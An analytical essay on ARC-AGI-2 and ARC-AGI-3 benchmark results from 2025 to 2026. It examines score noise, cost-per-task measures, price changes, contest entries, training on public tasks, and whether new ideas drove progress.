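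ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences between the released o3 and o3-preview, as OpenAI described them. The released model could interpret images, while o3-preview handled only text. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and did not offer it with as much compute as o3-preview had used. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, but did not train the released model on them directly. On ARC-AGI-1, the released o3 scored 53% at medium reasoning, against o3-preview's 75.7%. With so many changes at once, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the drop came from using less compute and how much from not training directly on the tasks.

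At high reasoning, o3 and o4-mini often timed out. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 answered 15 of the 120 tasks and got 6% right (about one task), while o4-mini answered 11 and got 18% right (two tasks). ARC Prize normally marks missing answers as wrong, as it did when o3 at medium reasoning failed to answer seven of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. But it left the high-reasoning runs off the leaderboard.

Scoring only the returned answers would have overstated the models' performance. Early answers were correct more often, and the models had also tended to fail the unanswered tasks at lower reasoning settings. Later results support ARC Prize's decision not to score the models that way. By June, it had scores for both models at high reasoning, and o4-mini's 18% had fallen to 6.1%.

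### How much the differences mean

One task is worth 0.83 points, so most scores in the table are within a few tasks of each other. Some scores include a fraction of a task, such as Grok 3 Mini's 0.4% in June, which is almost exactly half a task. These fractions suggest that ARC Prize gives partial credit when a system solves one of several test inputs. By the 5% threshold, the March and April results show only that every system scored near zero, and they don't rank the systems.

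ARChitects solved three or four tasks and o3-mini-high solved none. If the two were equally able and their task sets equally hard, one system would account for all the solved tasks by chance a quarter of the time with three tasks and an eighth of the time with four. The apparent lead was gone by 14 May 2025, when the paper's table gave semi-private scores for both, with o3-mini-high at 3.0% and ARChitects at 2.5%. Neither source explains why o3-mini-high's score rose. A second run with fewer timeouts could account for it, and so could luck, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

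The June scores were the first to pass 5%, but they were also too close together to rank the models. Claude Opus 4 solved 10 of 120 tasks, so its underlying success rate on puzzles like these could plausibly be anything from 5% to 15%. For o3 at high reasoning, the range is about 3% to 12%. Chance could easily explain the two-task gap between them, as well as the gap between o3 and o3-pro. The average person scores roughly 50% to 70%, which is too far above the models' scores to be due to chance.

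ARC Prize advised readers that month to compare systems on ARC-AGI-1 and to keep ARC-AGI-2 for spotting breakthroughs. This is sensible, especially for comparing efficiency, because when scores are near zero, a chart of cost per task mostly shows which systems spend the least on failed attempts.

Cost per solved task is also misleading on its own. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $8 per solved task, half of what ARC Prize paid its human testers for each solution, but it solved only about seven of the 120 puzzles. Raising its spending to the human level would not have solved the rest.

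### Is cost a good measure?

In June, Knoop argued in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* that developers should report all benchmarks on two axes, score and cost. "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science," he wrote. A developer can "buy" accuracy by letting a model reason for longer, adding methods that check and recombine its chains of thought, or running many chains in parallel and taking a vote. Each of these raises the score but lowers efficiency.

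The o3-preview runs support his point whichever price is used, because the ratio between their costs is always about 170. Money also has the advantage of applying to both people and machines, which is why ARC Prize chose it. In 2024, ARC Prize called it "a solid starting point" and left open what the final measure should be.

Comparisons between companies, or between dates, are much weaker because ARC Prize uses retail prices and does not try to separate a provider's profit margin from its cost of running the model. On 10 June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 for output (VentureBeat, *OpenAI announces 80% price drop for o3, its most powerful reasoning model*). In OpenAI's announcement, *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro*, edwinarbus (2025) wrote, "Same exact model—just cheaper."

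Because of the price cut, o3 at high reasoning cost $0.83 per task in June, less than the $2.52 that medium reasoning had cost in April. At the new price, the April run would have cost about $0.50 per task. OpenAI attributed the cut to better software for running the model, so some of it may reflect a real gain in efficiency. VentureBeat also saw it as a move against cheaper competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

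Claims about progress also depend on the assumed price. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a news analysis from December 2025, measured a year of efficiency gains on ARC-AGI-1 from a starting point of roughly $4,500 per task. Had it used the price ARC Prize had assumed until that month, the gain would have been seven and a half times as large.

The figures also leave out the cost of training, on which ARC Prize sets no spending limit. o3-preview's training included practice on ARC puzzles. The $17 for people likewise leaves out their upbringing and schooling, but those included no such practice.

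Measuring tokens instead of dollars would have spared ARC Prize the repricing episode, because token counts don't change with prices. But token counts are hard to compare between models. A token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and models divide the same material into tokens differently. A user who replied to edwinarbus found that one small image counted as 232 tokens in o3 and 262 in o3-pro. Token counts also can't be used to compare models with people, who don't produce tokens.

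Time can be measured for people as well as models, but a developer with enough machines can make almost any search look quick. o3-preview took 1.3 minutes per task with six samples and 13.8 minutes with 1,024, so about 170 times as many samples took less than 11 times as long, presumably because many ran at once. The six-sample version was faster than the crowd-workers who tried ARC-AGI-1, who took more than four minutes per attempt.

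Energy is the closest measure of the physical effort of solving a puzzle, and people would do very well by it. ARC Prize puts people's energy use at "mere cents" per task. However, a tester who uses a model through an API can see the bill and the token count but can't measure the electricity. The most useful record for commercial models is therefore the cost, the number of tokens and the token price on the day, so that readers can recalculate the cost when the price changes.

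## How scores and costs changed, July 2025 to December 2026

In June 2025 the best model solved about 10 of the 120 semi-private tasks. By 17 November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 was solving 115 of them (95.8%). Most of the increase came between November 2025 and February 2026.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 16% | $2.17 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 9.9% | $0.73 |
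| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (x-high) | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro (high) | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash (max) | 61.4% | $0.04 |

In a passage quoted by a Hacker News commenter, Google's documentation describes Deep Think's 84.6% as a verified semi-private score. The $13.62 cost figure is less reliable because it comes from Summarizer's *ARC-AGI Benchmark Validity*, an automated digest of forum comments.

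Later models raised the top score by a few points. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4% in July, at a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders. ARC Prize's *Results* lists three November models: GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. These scores are within 2.4 tasks of each other, which is too close to rank the models. Opus 5's record on the public tasks gives a sense of the noise. It solved 114 of 120 at maximum effort and 109 at high effort, but the two runs differed on 11 tasks, three of which only the high-effort run solved.

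The *Results* table lists scores but not costs, so Knoop's complaint about reporting accuracy alone now applies to one of the Foundation's own pages, though the leaderboard chart still plots both.

### When AI passed the average person

The date when AI matched the human average depends on where that average lies between 50% and 70%. The critics' estimate of at most 53% comes from a forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, which concludes that GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 Pro system with Poetiq's software had both passed it. On that estimate, AI matched the average person in December 2025 and already cost far less than $17, since GPT-5.2 at its x-high setting cost $1.90.

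Using ARC Prize's own figure of 60% moves the date to early 2026. AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 69.17% on 5 February. Deep Think passed the top of the human range later that month, for less than $17 if the reported cost is right.

However, people cost only $9 to $11 per task by ARC Prize's method for counting AI costs, so Deep Think was still more expensive than an average person, though much more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the average person on both accuracy and cost, scoring 77.1% on 19 February. Imbue's solver called that model repeatedly on each public task and still cost only $8.71 per task, so a single pass must have cost less. By July, DeepSeek matched the score of ARC Prize's average person at less than 1/200 of the cost.

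### The prize entries

Among the contest entries, which run offline on the private set under the Kaggle limit, scores rose in 2025 without any extra spending per task. ARC Prize (2025), in *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis*, counts 1,455 teams in that year's contest. NVARC won with 24.03% at $0.20 per task, and the ARChitects came second with 16.53%. In March the ARChitects' older program had scored about 3% at $0.25 per task.

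Both teams used test-time training. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed after training. With test-time training, the solver adjusts them for each puzzle. It creates more example pairs by rotating the grids or swapping colours in the ones provided, trains briefly on the enlarged set, and then answers the test input. NVARC also trained its system beforehand on large numbers of software-generated puzzles and added parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model.

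That model has only 7 million weights. It drafts an answer and then improves it in up to 16 steps, and it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC is smaller, with 76,000 weights and no training before the test. It starts afresh on each puzzle and looks for the shortest description that reproduces the examples, which takes about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. It scored 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model, trained from scratch in an hour and a half, that scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

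These programs are very cheap, but in 2025 none made much progress on the longer rules of ARC-AGI-2. Combining methods helped, and Case and Danger scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard by joining their symbolic solver, AlexNot, to NVARC's system. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on the same leaderboard in 2026.

ARC Prize announced on 4 December 2026 that the contest had been won outright, with four teams passing 85% on the private set. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. Chen's score is about five and a half tasks below GPT-6.2's. Chance could explain that gap, although the two systems answered different sets of tasks. Chen's system also ran without an internet connection, so it could not call a commercial model.

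Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives a cost per task for Chen's system or describes its method. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the rules for 2026, required entries to reach 85% within Kaggle's efficiency limits but left the hardware allowance to be announced at the launch. If that allowance was similar to the one for 2025, the system cost at most about 21 cents per task. All the winning solutions are open source, so other researchers can measure the cost.

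The prize money is a poorer guide to the achievement than the score. In the rules, the organisers promised the Grand Prize to the top entry whether or not it reached 85%, because 2026 was the last year for ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle. They also promised $200,000 to the first solution to pass 85%. Faisal, however, reports that four teams shared a $150,000 pool, so the organisers seem to have changed the terms.

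### What raised the scores

ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". In a refinement loop, a system proposes a rule, checks it against the example pairs, and uses the errors to revise it until it fits every example. Berman's plain-English solver and Pang's solver, which wrote Python and built up a library of reusable pieces, both worked this way.

The clearest measurement comes from Poetiq, a company that wrapped such a loop around Gemini 3 Pro. The score rose 23 points, from 31% to 54%, while the cost rose 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. That is about 4.4 points per doubling of cost. The o3-preview runs on ARC-AGI-1 had gained only 1.6 points per doubling, but they started from a much higher score, where gains are harder to make.

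Within the same month, GPT-5.2 reached nearly the same score at a sixteenth of the cost with no outside software. ARC Prize had predicted that refinement would move "behind the API" and become part of the commercial models. A long chain of thought already does something similar. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 found that its solution failed a requirement and re-examined the grid. Some of this checking doesn't help. On one task, Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000.

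Outside software helped newer models less, as we would expect if models were absorbing these loops. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) reports that a 350-line program, which lets a model write and run code, raised scores on the public tasks by 20 points for Opus 4.5 and 10 for GPT-5.2. Imbue's method raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by seven points. The stronger models also had fewer tasks left to solve, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

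Training mattered at least as much as the amount of reasoning. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model scored 46% at low effort, 56% at high and 61.4% at maximum. Going from low to maximum effort added about 15 points, but even at low effort the model beat Opus 4.5, the best commercial model eight months earlier.

Cheaper tokens lowered costs, but by less than the cut in list prices. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* advertises an introductory price per token that is half the original price of Gemini 3.6 Flash. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that the cost per task on its set of benchmarks fell by only 30%. If the firm priced the older model at its original rate, the new model would have cost about 40% more per task at equal token prices. The discount expires at the end of 2026, which will raise the cost per task even if the model doesn't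 change.

### The 390-fold fall in cost

When ARC Prize verified GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, it announced a 390-fold improvement in efficiency over one year on ARC-AGI-1. The comparison is between the 1,024-sample run of o3-preview, which scored 87.5%, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task. The 390-fold figure depends on which borrowed price is used for o3-preview.

| Price applied to o3-preview | Its cost per task | Fall to $11.64 |
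|---|---|---|
| Released o3, after the June 2025 cut | $456 | 39-fold |
| o1 | $3,420 | 294-fold |
| o3-pro (ARC Prize's choice) | $4,560 | 392-fold |
| o1-pro | $34,200 | 2,938-fold |

The claim certainly supports a large fall, but it can vary by a factor of 75, so it doesn't support a more exact figure.

ARC-AGI-2 allows a better estimate, because the starting and ending costs are both real prices. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% for $1.90 in December 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% for $0.04 the following July, a nearly 50-fold fall in cost in under eight months. GPT-5.2 Pro's $15.72 would be a misleading starting point, because the ordinary GPT-5.2 did about as well for an eighth of the money. It would give a 393-fold fall, by coincidence almost the same as the announced figure. The 50-fold fall reflects both better models and lower prices. DeepSeek charges less per token than OpenAI, but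 without token counts it is impossible to say how much of the fall that explains.

### How familiar the puzzles were

Models may also have improved because they had seen a lot of ARC material in training. ARC Prize found a sign of this while testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. Its prompts presented the grids as arrays of digits and did not mention ARC or colours, but the model's reasoning matched digits to the correct ARC colours, as in "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)".

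This shows that the model had learned the format, which anyone can learn from the public tasks, but not that it had seen hidden answers. ARC Prize worried instead that if the public and hidden puzzles are similar enough, a model trained heavily on the public ones will do well on the hidden ones without being equally good at unfamiliar problems. The Foundation believed this was happening, "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell".

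A comparison between the public and semi-private sets offers some support. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.1% on the public tasks in Imbue's test and 77.1% on the semi-private tasks, although people found the two sets about equally hard. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 40, but differences between the two test set-ups may account for part of the gap. Opus 5's gap was smaller, 95.0% against 90.4%, and could easily be due to chance. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq saw similar drops in many models. The 75% that Poetiq reached with GPT-5.2 on public tasks is therefore weak evidence that AI had passed the human average.

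Leaked answers can't explain Chen's 91.25%, because no outside party had seen the private tasks. Access to public puzzles isn't enough to produce a high score either. Every developer has that access, yet in October and November 2026 ARC Prize recorded 1.9% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 23.5% for Reflection's Beam 1.0 and 81.7% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. Developers may differ in how many ARC-like puzzles they train on, and few disclose the number.

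In the same table, an October version of DeepSeek's open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scored 78.1%. That result contradicts the impression from earlier in 2026 that open-weight models were poor at these puzzles.

### Were new ideas needed?

At the launch, ARC Prize argued that scaling up existing methods would not beat ARC-AGI-2 and that progress needed new ideas. The claim has held up in its narrowest form, since GPT-4.5, a very large model without extended reasoning, scored zero. Refinement loops and test-time training could also count as the new ideas ARC Prize had called for.

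Reasoning models already existed in March 2025, and so did test-time training, which the ARChitects had used to win the 2024 contest. The commercial models that reached 95% appear to have been developed from the ones that scored near zero, with better training and more reasoning. Their developers publish few details, so an unannounced breakthrough is possible, but the record can be explained without one.

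In December 2025, ARC Prize refined its position, writing that engineering was now the main obstacle to accuracy, while the efficiency gap "remains bottlenecked by science and ideas". Later results weakened this claim too. Within eight months DeepSeek was scoring 61.4% for a fraction of the contest's budget per task, and within a year four teams had met the accuracy target inside the contest's limits. Chen's code may contain an idea that counts as science, but if so, four teams either found it or met the target without it.

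The stronger defence of the Foundation's view is that success on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles did not at first carry over to the interactive ones in its successor, ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 75.83% on ARC-AGI-2, according to AI Stats, but only 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Inkling 2 Small still had a similar gap in November, scoring 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

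### Efficiency in ARC-AGI-3 and the $10,000 cap

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Its score includes efficiency by comparing the number of actions an AI system takes with the number people take, so it does not depend on borrowed prices or discounts. It also does not count reasoning, so a move made after an hour of reasoning still counts as one action.

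ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Under the standard set-up, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, its best run scored 62.7% and cost $26,098. With an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% and cost $18,817. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the semi-private test has 55 games. If that number still applied, the standard run cost about $475 per game, more than twice what a tester in San Diego earned in a 90-minute session.

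The standard runs cost less with more reasoning, the opposite of the usual pattern on ARC-AGI-2. Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort. Medium effort cost $48,090 because Astra took more actions than at higher effort, each requiring another call to the model.

The software around a model matters as much as effort. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6's gain to keeping the model's reasoning and compressing long histories. Faisal reports that by December, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking at 81.2%. ARC Prize rightly reports results with and without an adapter separately, since a single number would hide the 30-point difference.

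ARC Prize has not kept to its $10,000 cap on leaderboard runs for ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.8 exceeded the cap while scoring 1.5%, and ARC Prize then said it would set a hard maximum per game. It also declined to retest six earlier models with a corrected prompt because that would have cost about $40,000. A full run of GPT-5.6 then cost close to $20,000, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and Astra's cost more. On 9 September, six days after publishing the Astra results, ARC Prize still stated under its leaderboard that it showed only systems costing less than $10,000. The cap no longer matters on ARC-AGI-2, where DeepSeek's run of all 120 tasks cost about $5.
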